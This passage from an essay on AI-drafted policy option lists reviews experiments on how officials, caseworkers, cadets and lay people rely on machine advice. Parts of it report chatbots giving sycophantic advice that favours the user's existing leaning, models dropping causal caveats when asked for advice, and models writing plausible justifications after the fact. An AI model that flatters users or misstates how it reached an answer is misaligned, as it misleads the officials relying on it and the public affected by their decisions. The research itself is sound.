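Option lists can also differ when nobody has a hidden aim, because models pick out different things from the documents they work from. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) gave models from six companies the same instructions for scoring AI policies from 0 to 100 on national security, safety, civil rights, competition and industrial policy. The models all identified national security as the main subject of the AI provisions in a US defence act. But GPT-5.2 also scored the provisions 46 for safety, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored them 43.75. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored them zero for both competition and civil rights.

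*When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split over a Biden administration rule on which countries could get the most powerful American AI systems. When asked what the rule was about, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all described it as a national security document. When given a detailed checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also found its cybersecurity safeguards, compliance requirements and audits, while Grok still treated it mainly as an export control. An agency that changes vendors, or just installs a new version, may therefore change which parts of a policy its system identifies.

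These comparisons show that models differ, but not which is right. The researchers' own scoring tool spread its scores more evenly than the commercial models did, but they acknowledge that its method of comparing texts may partly explain this. They also used only one style of prompt, and another might narrow the differences. They did not ask any model to propose policies, but a model that finds nothing about civil rights in a document is probably less likely to suggest an option that protects them.

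What an analysis finds depends on the method as well as the model. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes how Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle had 63 United Nations documents on AI analysed in four ways. Five experts read the documents closely and caught assumptions and connections that the texts left implicit. A statistical program sorted the documents into 14 rough topics but provided no supporting quotations. The researchers used a customised version of GPT-4 to get 713 labels for passages, from which they built 12 themes. An automated script that sent each document to a GPT model returned 473 labels and 57 overlapping themes, and the researchers reduced those themes to nine.

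All four methods produced the same core subjects, such as human rights and security, so the choice of method is unlikely to hide a major theme, though it is more likely to affect smaller ones. To reduce 57 themes to nine, the researchers had to write rules for merging them, and those rules determined which themes remained. An official who reads only the final nine wouldn't know about the rest.

*Harder, better, faster, stronger*, from the Joseph Rowntree Foundation (JRF), a British anti-poverty charity, raises a related concern about Consult, the government's tool for sorting consultation responses. It argues that such analysis favours counting and may lose the "golden nugget", a single quotation or story that changes how an official thinks. JRF admits that officials are rarely free to act on one response, but a useful option may come from one person. If a single heating engineer among 50,000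 respondents suggests boiler loans, a summary of the most common themes will probably omit the idea.

### Human staff do this too

Officials have always decided which options ministers see. Romer and Rosenthal's drafter was a person, and leaving out the grant would have the same effect if a language model did it. AI drafting makes the problem worse only if its omissions are harder to see, challenge or explain than a person's.

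A model's leanings are harder to see at first than an official's. A minister knows that the finance ministry likes cheap options and that her housing team likes insulation, so she can allow for both. She is unlikely to know what a particular model tends to leave out, and the next version may leave out something else. But a model is much easier to test than an official, who would remember earlier drafts if asked to write the same paper again. An analyst can run the same request 50 times, change the wording or the vendor, and see how the options change.

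AI could also make it easier to challenge a list. A political adviser or a charity can now produce a rival list in minutes, when it might once have taken weeks. In the worked example, replacing a long delay with a short one cuts the minister's spending from 7 to 5, when she wants 4. I think this is the best argument for AI drafting of option lists, although a rival list helps only if it contains something different.

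Having several offices draft options may not catch an omission if they all use the same model. Suppose any drafter has a 20% chance of overlooking the boiler loans. If three offices draft independently, the chance that all three overlook them is 0.8%. If all three adopt the same list from the same model, it is 20%. The real gap is smaller, because officials who trained together and read the same reports aren't fully independent, and separate runs of one model can differ. The differences between vendors suggest that using several models would catch more omissions, but a government that buys one tool for every department loses that benefit.

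Human drafters have the clearest advantage in answerability. If a parliamentary committee asks why the boiler loans weren't on the list, the official who drafted it can say whether he considered them and why he rejected them. He may be evasive or misremember, but the committee can question him further and ask his colleagues. A language model asked the same question will produce a plausible reason that may have nothing to do with how the list came about. The official who cleared an AI draft is still formally responsible for it, and as Leam points out, a better model doesn't settle who answers for the evidence in a briefing. But if he checked only the three options in the draft, he may be able to defend them all without knowing that a fourth was possible.

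## What stated trade-offs show and what they hide

A paper can list all the right options and still mislead the minister about their trade-offs. Suppose the heating paper describes insulation this way: "Option C reaches fewer homes but offers the best long-term value for money." The sentence is worded as a plain finding, though it combines several kinds of claim and evidence can settle only some of them.

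### Facts, forecasts, criteria and weights

| Part | In the heating paper | What a reader can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts | Insulating a home costs £4,000 | Whether the source supports the figure |
| Forecasts | Each home will save £350 a year for 20 years | The method and data now, the result only later |
| Criteria | The options compete on value for money | Whether something the minister cares about is missing |
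| Weights | A pound saved in 20 years counts for less than a pound today | Whether the paper states the weight, and whether another weight changes the result |

The boundaries between these parts aren't sharp. Contractors' invoices can show that insulating a home cost £4,000 last year. But installers may raise their prices if the scheme insulates 100,000 homes at once, so using £4,000 as next year's cost is a forecast too.

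A forecast in a table is easy to mistake for a fact. The flight-planning program in Layton's experiment treated weather forecasts as certain, and a cell that contains only "£350" presents an estimate in much the same way. A range of £200 to £400 would at least show the minister that the figure could be wrong.

The criteria and the weights depend on what the minister wants, so no source can settle them. She is the best judge of them, but only if she can see them. A table can look complete when a criterion is missing, and a weight can be hidden inside a number that looks technical.

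### One number that reverses the verdict

The discount rate is such a number. It is the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year that people have to wait for it. Option C saves households £35m a year for 20 years, starting a year from now. At a discount rate of r, those savings are worth this much today:

value today = £35m / (1 + r) + £35m / (1 + r)² + … + £35m / (1 + r)²⁰

| Discount rate | Value today of C's savings | Value per £1 spent |
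| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | £700m | £1.75 |
| 3.5% | £497m | £1.24 |
| 6% | £401m | £1.00 |
| 10% | £298m | £0.74 |

The rebate and the grant pay out within the year, so discounting hardly changes their £1 of benefit for each £1 spent. At a discount rate of 3.5%, the insulation is better value for money than either, but at 10% its benefits don't cover its £400m cost. The ranking reverses at about 6%, with no change to the homes, the insulation or the bills.

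Most of the difference comes from the later years. At 3.5%, the £350 that a household saves in year 20 is worth £176 today, and at 10% it is worth £52.

Choosing the discount rate is partly a forecast, for example of what else the government could earn or save with the money, and partly a judgement about how much help this winter matters compared with help in the 2040s. The minister would recognise that judgement as political if someone put it to her, but it may appear in the paper as a technical assumption in a footnote, or not at all. If an official asks a language model for the option with the best value for money, the model may pick a rate without anyone requesting or noticing it.

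The assumed annual saving and how long it lasts matter nearly as much. At a 3.5% discount rate, the insulation covers its cost only if it saves each home at least £281 a year for 20 years. If it saves £350 a year, the savings have to last about 15 years. If it saves only £200, as the trial in the ministry's files found, option C would not cover its cost over 20 years at any positive discount rate.

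### Adding or dropping a criterion

Each option ranks first on a different figure, as the opening example showed. Combining several criteria doesn't settle the order either, even with the discount rate fixed at 3.5%. One simple method gives the best option on each criterion 100 points, gives the others points in proportion, and averages the results. The table below also assumes that the poorest households get 40% of the rebate money, as before, and 40% of the insulation.

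| Criterion | A: rebate | B: grant | C: insulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value for money | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| Speed (share paid within the year) | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Share that reaches the poorest | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Number of households helped | 100 | 40 | 5 |

A drafter could defend any of the following selections, and each option comes first on its own in at least one of them.

| Criteria used, with equal weights | A | B | C | Order |
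| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value for money | 80 | 80 | 100 | C, then A and B |
| Value for money and speed | 90 | 90 | 50 | A and B, then C |
| Value for money and the poorest | 60 | 90 | 70 | B, C, A |
| Value for money, speed and the poorest | 73 | 93 | 47 | B, A, C |
| Value for money, speed and households helped | 93 | 73 | 35 | A, B, C |

Adding speed moves the insulation from first to last. Adding the poorest households instead puts the grant first and the rebate last.

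Equal weights are also a choice. With value for money and speed as the only criteria, C comes first again only if value for money counts about five times as much as speed. The scoring method also affects the result, so an official could change the result without changing the evidence or the stated weights. If the worst option on each criterion gets 0 points instead of a proportional score, A and B drop from 80 to 0 on value for money, and all three options tie at 50.

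Scoring is still useful. A minister learns much more from the second table than from a paper that contains only one of its rows. She can see that the decision depends on speed and on the effect on the poorest, and can say which matters to her.

### What reasons do to readers

Experiments suggest that giving reasons often makes people accept advice whether it is good or bad, so the reasons that most papers give with their figures may not help the minister judge those figures.

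Bansal and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), tested this with more than 1,500 people. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone. One group saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words from the review or a short written argument for the answer.

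With the confidence score alone, people judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, more than either the AI (84%) or unaided people (82%). Adding an explanation left them at 88%. The average barely changed because explanations of the recommended answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. The same pattern appeared with the law questions, for which one of the researchers had written a logical-sounding argument for every wrong answer, in the same tone as the arguments for the right ones. A language model can write such an argument for any option in a policy paper within seconds.

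The exception was book reviews, where people did about 5% better with an explanation than without one when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes themselves, so they learned to rely on it less. Officials might also learn to rely less on a model that makes obvious mistakes, but the £350 a year error isn't obvious.

In one version of the experiment, people saw explanations for the AI's two most likely answers whenever its confidence was low. They agreed with the AI less often on those items, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. The researchers also analysed comments from participants who saw explanations. Only about 5% of these participants said they had used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning, and some had used them to read faster.

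The reasons in an AI-drafted paper may also be written to support a conclusion that is already fixed. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied such reasons in *From Text to Trust*. One AI system predicted either a person's income or whether a defendant would reoffend, and GPT-4 then explained how each fact about the person could support that prediction. GPT-4 had no access to how the first system worked, so its explanations were justifications written afterwards. Its instructions described the purpose as increasing people's trust in AI advice. Participants who saw the justifications, one by one or all together, were not significantly more accurate than those who saw only the prediction.

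In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used a program to choose which justifications to show, based on how earlier participants had reacted to them. People then saw fewer justifications, relied less on wrong predictions and made more accurate decisions. A ministry would struggle to copy the method, because the program has to learn from many past decisions with known answers. But the result suggests that a long list of justifications can be worse than a short one.

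### When checking is cheap

Reasons sometimes help people reject wrong advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If reading an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, they may do neither and accept the answer.

They tested this with mazes. In the first study, 340 people had to say which of four exits led out of each maze. The mazes were grids of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half of the participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

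In the small mazes, the highlighted route made no difference to over-reliance, as the researchers had predicted. They had expected it to help in the medium mazes, but it didn't. In the large mazes it reduced over-reliance, presumably because finding the exit alone was hard, while following a coloured line was still easy. Later studies in the series found less over-reliance when a correct answer paid more, and when the explanation was easier to follow than written directions such as "left, up, right".

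Estimating what insulation saves is hard for a minister, as solving a very large maze would be, so an explanation that is easy to check could help her a lot. But in the experiment, each wrong route visibly ran into a wall, so anyone who followed it knew that the AI had made a mistake. A fluent paragraph about the £350 may contain no such visible error. The options paper could make a problem easier to see by printing the trial's size, date and type of home beside the figure. An official might then quickly notice that the trial covered 40 detached houses, although the scheme is mostly for flats.

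This also helps reconcile the maze study with the review and law-school experiments. Reading an argument about a law-school question takes about as much effort as thinking about the question, and a good argument for a wrong answer looks much like a good argument for a right one. So an easy check probably isn't enough unless it can expose the error.

### Two drafts with different weights

The pension experiment by Choi and colleagues is closer to a choice between policies because it had no single correct answer. In spring 2024, 400 employed adults in South Korea divided an imaginary pension among 11 investment products. They could see each product's past returns and risk, and their portfolio's simulated return determined a small bonus. Each participant then saw one of two AI recommendations and could revise the allocation.

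The two OpenAI models that produced the recommendations used the same table of products but struck different balances between risk and return. GPT-4 Turbo put 30% of the money into one very risky product, whereas GPT-4o spread the money widely and put 40% into the two safest. GPT-4 Turbo's portfolio offered about three percentage points more expected return a year and about six points more volatility. Each model's answers also varied when it was given the same request 100 times. The researchers used each model's most common answer, which came up 32 times for GPT-4 Turbo and only 16 times for GPT-4o.

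About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios. Those who got the riskier advice took on more risk and had a higher expected return, but their return relative to risk did not detectably improve. If ministers respond in the same way, the government could accept more or less risk depending on which model an official happened to use, even when every figure in each model's draft is correct.

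Half of the participants also saw a short paragraph of reasons for the recommended portfolio. Pass-through was 41% with the reasons and 32% without, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.18). A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from 4 points lower with reasons to 22 points higher, so the reasons could still have had a fairly large effect.

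The participants weren't very good at reading the trade-off, even with the numbers in front of them. When asked after their decision, 27% believed that their original portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the recommendation, but this was true for only 3%. Some may have adopted the belief after deciding, to justify ignoring the advice.

### The doubts that models leave out

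A trade-off table needs to report doubts about cause and effect. If bills fell by £350 a year in homes whose owners had chosen to insulate, some of the drop may have come from those owners also turning down their heating, or from a mild winter. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) tested whether language models mention such problems.

One researcher wrote six scenarios about companies that had adopted AI, each with a correlation that didn't establish a cause. In one, employees wrote reports 40% faster after the firm adopted AI, but the firm may have improved its procedures at the same time. He gave four models the same statistics with two different prompts, one for an academic examination of the data and one for management advice that someone could present at a meeting. He counted an answer as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation.

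| Model | Cautious when asked to examine the data | Cautious when asked for advice | Cautious after a follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

The follow-up was a single sentence that asked the model to reconsider its judgement from the perspective of causal relationships, without mentioning any particular problem with the data. So the models could usually find the problems, but left them out when asked for advice.

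How cautiously the models answer seems to depend heavily on the wording of the request. Five of the six advice scenarios took the course of action for granted, for instance by asking how to present a proposal effectively. Only one of the 200 answers to those five was cautious. The sixth asked how the company should judge the matter, and three of the models were cautious every time. An official who asks a model to explain to the cabinet why insulation is the best option is also taking the course of action for granted.

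The study is smaller than its 480 answers suggest, because they come from ten repetitions of six scenarios, all in Japanese and all about adopting AI. Only one scenario used the open question, and Okumura noticed that difference after seeing the results. Claude Opus 4.7 scored every answer, including its own. Okumura rescored 50 answers without seeing the model's scores and agreed with 90% of them, but all 50 were Claude's own answers. These problems are unlikely to explain all of the gap between the two requests because it is so wide, but the exact percentages may not hold for health or energy policy.

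### Agreeable advice

A model may also slant its reasons towards what the reader already thinks, which researchers call sycophancy. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) measured both the slant and its effect on choices. They recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each ten of 30 tasks, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or estimating a tax bill. In one task, participants said how strongly they supported a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation.

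People first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone or after a few minutes with a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or one instructed to boost their confidence in their leaning. The person's first message to either chatbot revealed their leaning.

Of the points the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported the person's leaning. Even so, the gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, after they talked to it. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% of them predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart. It came close to doing so in only one task, about the price of coffee, so support for the inflationary policy showed no significant polarisation either.

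Conlon and Schwardmann think the advice contained enough useful information to outweigh the slant. Someone who hears 62 points in favour of a leaning also hears 38 against it, and some of those may be new. In tasks with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot made people slightly more accurate. The more sycophantic chatbot raised the supporting share to 77%, and the narrowing effect almost disappeared. It improved accuracy less than the ordinary chatbot did, though the difference wasn't always significant. It also made people more certain of their choices.

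This is mildly reassuring about a slanted options paper, provided that it still includes a fair number of points against the favoured option. But a narrower gap isn't always good, because ministers with different priorities should often choose differently, as in the mirror test. When the same model makes their choices more alike, it may have corrected a mistake, or it may have replaced some of their priorities with its own weighting of the criteria. In the experiment, people felt more certain on tasks without a right answer, but that doesn't show which of these happened.

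### Advice that people liked and didn't follow

A donation experiment shows that people's opinion of advice can reveal little about how much it influenced them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

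The AI wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers and gave reasons for its recommendations far more often. People rated it much more rational and trustworthy. It also endorsed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

Average donations were £26 after AI advice, £28 after human advice and £30 without advice. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the evidence that advice had no effect was only weak to moderate. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that AI advice could have lowered donations by as much as £10 or raised them by as much as £1.

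The result fits the pension experiment better than it first appears to. The pension advice came in two very different versions, so there was a large difference in advice that could have affected people's decisions. In the donation experiment, the AI and the human advisers suggested almost the same amounts when they suggested any, about £37 and £36. The AI seems to have adapted to the person it was talking to, since it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts when Maier and colleagues asked it to make the decision itself.

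A ministry that surveys its officials about AI-drafted papers would therefore learn whether they like the drafts, but not how much the drafts affect their decisions. Officials could rate the drafts highly whether the effect was large or there was none.

### When trade-offs inform a choice

These findings suggest a practical difference between two ways of writing up option C. The first is the sentence about the "best long-term value for money". A model could add five paragraphs of relevant, well-written reasons to it, and the minister still could not discover that the £350 was wrong or that a 10% discount rate would reverse the verdict. If the model wrote those paragraphs to support a conclusion it already had, they are likely to make an unsound draft about as convincing as a sound one.

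The second version would give her something to test:

"Option C saves an estimated £350 a year per home, based on one trial of 40 detached houses. At a discount rate of 3.5%, it covers its cost only if the saving is at least £281 a year for 20 years. It ranks last if speed counts as much as value for money."

An official can compare the £281 with the £200 found in the trial in the ministry's files. The minister can decide how much speed matters to her without knowing how to discount a payment. She can also object that the text doesn't mention the poorest households. The second version is hardly longer than the first, but it shows each reader which part to check and what result would change the choice.

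A stated trade-off helps only if someone checks it. The conditions that helped in the maze study, an easy check and a reward for being right, are partly missing in a ministry, where feedback is slow. Thresholds can also be wrong, since a model that invents a trial can calculate a precise threshold from it. The official has to open at least the source for the figure the ranking depends on. If that source is missing or takes a week to find, the stated trade-off does little more than make the minister feel confident.

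## How civil servants and caseworkers treat machine advice in experiments

In a ministry, officials have to open the source behind the £350. Most experiments on machine advice tested students, pilots, doctors or lay people, and the few that tested public servants and similar staff had very different results from one another. Dutch civil servants overrode an algorithm's score about 95% of the time. American caseworkers who got a wrong answer from a chatbot did worse than random guessing. Part of the difference probably comes from the other information each group could see.

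### Three teachers and a score

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) reports three Dutch experiments in which participants acted as members of a school board. Each participant had to choose which of three teachers to let go after a trial year. A table showed a personnel officer's short written assessment of each teacher, which was positive, mixed or negative, and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. Half of the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

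The scores and the assessments always conflicted. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the negative assessment, and in some versions she had the best one. The researchers took the idea from the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job over an algorithm's score despite a good record.

The first two studies, in early 2020, recruited 605 and 904 ordinary citizens, since lay people can sit on Dutch school boards. The third, in February 2021, recruited 1,345 civil servants from ministries, local government, the police and other public bodies. The table shows the share of each group that let the lowest-scoring teacher go.

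| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citizens, study 1 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Citizens, study 2 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Civil servants, study 3 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

At least three-quarters of every group instead dismissed the teacher with the worst written assessment. Citizens followed the algorithm about as often as they followed the consultants, even when the two studies were combined. The combined sample could reliably detect a gap of about five percentage points, so a smaller one may exist. Civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the consultants. None of the three studies found automation bias, meaning extra deference to a machine.

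The participants may have been wrong to override the score, because anyone who believed the claim of 95% accuracy had a good reason to follow it. The task also had no correct answer, so over-reliance and under-reliance can't be calculated.

Each participant also made only one decision, with an unfamiliar tool, so this design wouldn't detect whether people stop checking because a machine has been right for months. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc explain the contrast with aviation and medicine in a similar way, and expect that officials may defer more as they gain experience with systems that perform well.

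### Compared with a human adviser or with no advice

The Dutch experiments tested whether people follow a machine's advice more than a human expert's. Skitka's cockpit experiment compared students with and without an aid. The same behaviour can produce different results in these two comparisons.

Suppose three groups of officials read the same evidence on heating. In the group that gets no recommendation, 20% choose insulation. The share is 50% when an economist recommends it and 50% when a language model does. The Dutch design compares the model with the economist, so it would show no automation bias, even though the model raised the share by 30 percentage points compared with no recommendation. If only 35% chose insulation on the model's advice, the Dutch design would show an aversion to machines, although the model would still have raised the share by 15 points.

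A ministry that plans to replace its economists' drafts with a model's needs a comparison between machine and human advice to learn whether officials would examine the new drafts less closely. If it is instead deciding whether papers should contain recommendations at all, it needs a comparison group that gets none. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared algorithmic advice with human advice because earlier studies of risk scores in American courts hadn't, and so couldn't establish whether people were reacting to the algorithm or would have reacted the same way to any expert's number.

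In the first two Dutch studies, about 11% of participants let go the teacher with the lowest score, and about 8% let go the third teacher, who had neither the lowest score nor the worst assessment. The researchers varied which of these two had the better assessment, so the gap of about three percentage points is a crude estimate of the low score's effect. This effect is small for a score with a claimed accuracy of 95%.

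### Advice that fits a stereotype

The second and third studies also tested for selective adherence, which means that people follow advice more readily when it fits their existing beliefs. Half of the participants saw the lowest-scoring teacher with the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, and the other half saw her with a typical Dutch surname. This part of the analysis covered only participants of Dutch descent, 792 citizens and 1,203 civil servants. The table again gives the share who let this teacher go.

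| Participants | Source of the score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citizens | Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens | Consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Citizens | Both together | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Civil servants | Algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants | Consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| Civil servants | Both together | 8.3% | 5.0% |

Citizens were more likely to follow a low score when the teacher had the Moroccan surname, but the evidence is weak. About 47 of 383 people followed it when the teacher had that surname, compared with 35 of 409 when the teacher did not. The p-value is 0.042 in a one-sided test, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction, and 0.083 in the usual two-sided test. The one-sided test is legitimate because Alon-Barkat and Busuioc registered their prediction in advance. But when they excluded people who hadn't read the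 task properly, the gap shrank (9.5% against 7%) and was no longer significant.

Nearly all of the citizens' gap came from those who thought consultants had produced the score. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the gap was one percentage point. The difference between these two gaps wasn't significant either, so the bias could be the same for both advisers or much stronger for human advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that replacing a human adviser with an algorithm doesn't eliminate selective adherence. I think their data are too limited to settle this for the algorithm. They cite laboratory experiments by Green and Chen that offer some support. Lay people predicting whether defendants would reoffend followed an algorithm more closely when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

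Civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to let the teacher go when she had the Moroccan surname, and the difference was significant in a two-sided test (p = 0.02). They answered the survey weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities flagged families for fraud checks using an algorithm that took nationality into account. A third of the civil servants brought up the scandal when asked for an example of a public algorithm.

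Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants wary of algorithms and of ethnic discrimination. As evidence, they point to the 498 civil servants who hadn't known that public bodies use algorithms. Of these, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, which isn't a significant difference. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider two other explanations less likely. Professional training may have made civil servants less prejudiced than citizens, or the civil servants may have given the answer that looked best because their survey panel had links to the government.

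The experiments can't separate these explanations because no civil servants did the task before the scandal. The scandal seems to explain the distrust of the algorithm well. For the surname results, a wish to look unprejudiced seems to me about as plausible an explanation as the scandal, and the scandal would have strengthened that wish too.

Selective adherence could also affect a choice between policies. Suppose an official believes that poor households would waste a £500 grant. He might accept, without checking its sources, a draft that ranks the grant last, but check the source of every figure in a draft that ranks it first. His record would show some drafts accepted and others challenged, as a careful reader's would. A ministry could test for this bias by giving both drafts to officials whose views it already knew.

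### Caseworkers with a chatbot

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, including a group that received no advice. The caseworkers help people apply for public benefits. They don't decide applications, but clients rely on what they say about the rules.

Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food assistance in California, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Experts who audit food-assistance cases had verified the correct answers. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers scripted the suggestions to control the chatbot's accuracy, which ranged from 53% to 100% across caseworkers.

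Caseworkers without suggestions got 49% of the questions right, and those with suggestions averaged 70%. For 35 of the questions, some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, so Gosciak and colleagues could compare the effects of right and wrong suggestions on the same questions. The last column below adds a calculation from their figures of how often a chatbot has to be right before its help does more good than harm.

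| Questions | Correct with no suggestion | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy of the chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| 11 medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| 20 hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 18.5% | 36% |

Guessing among four or five possible answers would produce a score of 20 to 25%, so the unaided caseworkers did no better than chance on hard questions, and a wrong suggestion could do little to lower their accuracy. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion led many to give up an answer they would probably have got right alone. The 81% in the easy row is very rough because it is based on only four questions.

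The same caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. With a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time, they answered 76% of questions correctly on average, about 20 points below what they would have scored by accepting every suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". On the 35 questions in the table, under-reliance (wrong answers after a correct suggestion) was 27%.

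The caseworkers both over-relied and under-relied on the chatbot because they couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. Their estimates of its accuracy were almost unrelated to its true accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They reported following about 70% of suggestions, and the rate didn't differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. More experienced caseworkers did hardly any better.

The Dutch participants had the contrary evidence in the same table as the score. Caseworkers who doubted a suggestion could check it only against their memory of the rules, because the researchers had asked them not to look anything up. I suspect this explains much of the difference between the two studies, although letting a teacher go is also a more personal decision than answering a question about deductions. If so, an options paper should print the £200 from the ministry's trial next to the model's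 £350. Gosciak and colleagues similarly suggest that chatbots should quote the relevant policy word for word, and they are testing whether this improves accuracy.

Real chatbots would probably help less than the scripted one, because experts had picked its best suggestions and caseworkers didn't have to work out what to ask. The chatbot that prompted the study answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76% of a subset when it had to answer in its own words, as it would at work. Staff can normally look up a rule, though, which might help them catch more errors. More than a third of the caseworkers failed an attention check, which the researchers think may reflect the competing demands of their real jobs.

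### Cadets and senior officers

Military staff also work with machine advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seconds to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then usually got advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The paper compares them with 702 people from nine countries who did the same task in 2022, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

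In the summary tables, cadets changed their answer 14% of the time and the public 23%. The paper's text gives lower rates, 6.5% and 11.6%, in a similar ratio. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they had read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they had read that it was still in training. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference to them, much as with the Dutch citizens. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets had better-calibrated trust in AI, and suggest military training may be the reason.

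A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds, they got 77% right, while the public got 52%, hardly better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to change their answer when an adviser disagrees. The cadets had also had three more years to get used to AI. But their response to the adviser's testing record is encouraging, because the public sample hardly responded to it.

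In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed a more senior group, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The October 2023 survey asked about AI for strategic decisions and varied the features of the system it described. The officers trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, when people kept some control over it and when an international body supervised it. Lushenko argues that this contradicts claims that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. But he measured what officers say they would trust, and a person who sets strict conditions in a survey may still accept a wrong recommendation when tired.

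### Document work at a central bank

Choosing between policy options first requires reading reports and analysing data. In *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context*, Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025) tested AI help with both tasks among 143 staff of the Central Bank of Ireland. Staff picked one task and did a first exercise without AI. The researchers then randomly gave some of them a tool built on GPT-4o for the main exercise.

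Staff who answered questions about insurers' financial reports did better with the tool. Their average quality score was 2.21, compared with 1.89 for those without it, a gain of 17%, or about 12% after adjusting for their background and their first exercise. They also reported taking 33 minutes instead of 50. Staff who analysed a large insurance dataset did worse with the tool, scoring 32.3 out of 40 compared with 36.5 for colleagues who used an ordinary spreadsheet, and saved no significant amount of time.

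The tool helped most when the answer was in one section of a report. It helped less, or did harm, when staff had to combine information from the whole document. An options paper requires a lot of combining, so a summary of one trial may be good while a comparison of savings, costs and eligible homes across several reports may contain more mistakes.

Fitzpatrick and colleagues graded finished answers, so their results don't show whether staff accepted the tool's errors or added their own. Newer models may do better at data analysis than GPT-4o did. The trial gives a ministry a reason to test each part of the drafting separately, because a good average grade could hide a weak calculation.

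### The evidence that policymakers would order

Burlacu's *GenAI* reports an experiment on what 813 Italian policymakers want from AI. According to the preregistered design (Bazzoli 2025, *Policymaker Preferences for Scientific Evidence Synthesis*), participants imagined that they had three months to develop a policy proposal and needed a summary of the research. They chose eight times between two summaries that differed in price, delivery time and who wrote them. An expert's summary took two weeks to two months and cost €1,000 to €4,000. An AI summary took a day to two weeks and cost €250 to €2,000. An AI summary reviewed by experts fell between the two.

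The policymakers strongly disliked summaries written by AI alone, even after Burlacu accounted for the savings in time and money. At the same price and speed, they preferred an AI summary reviewed by an expert to one written by an expert. They accepted AI more readily when they read that researchers had checked the model's summaries against those of human experts. Preferences didn't differ noticeably between political and administrative staff, but they did vary with people's general attitudes to AI.

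This is good evidence about which drafts policymakers would accept, though the participants may not represent all policymakers. If everyone on the contact list of about 13,000 was invited, only about 6% took part. The choices were also hypothetical, since nobody had to use the summary they picked.

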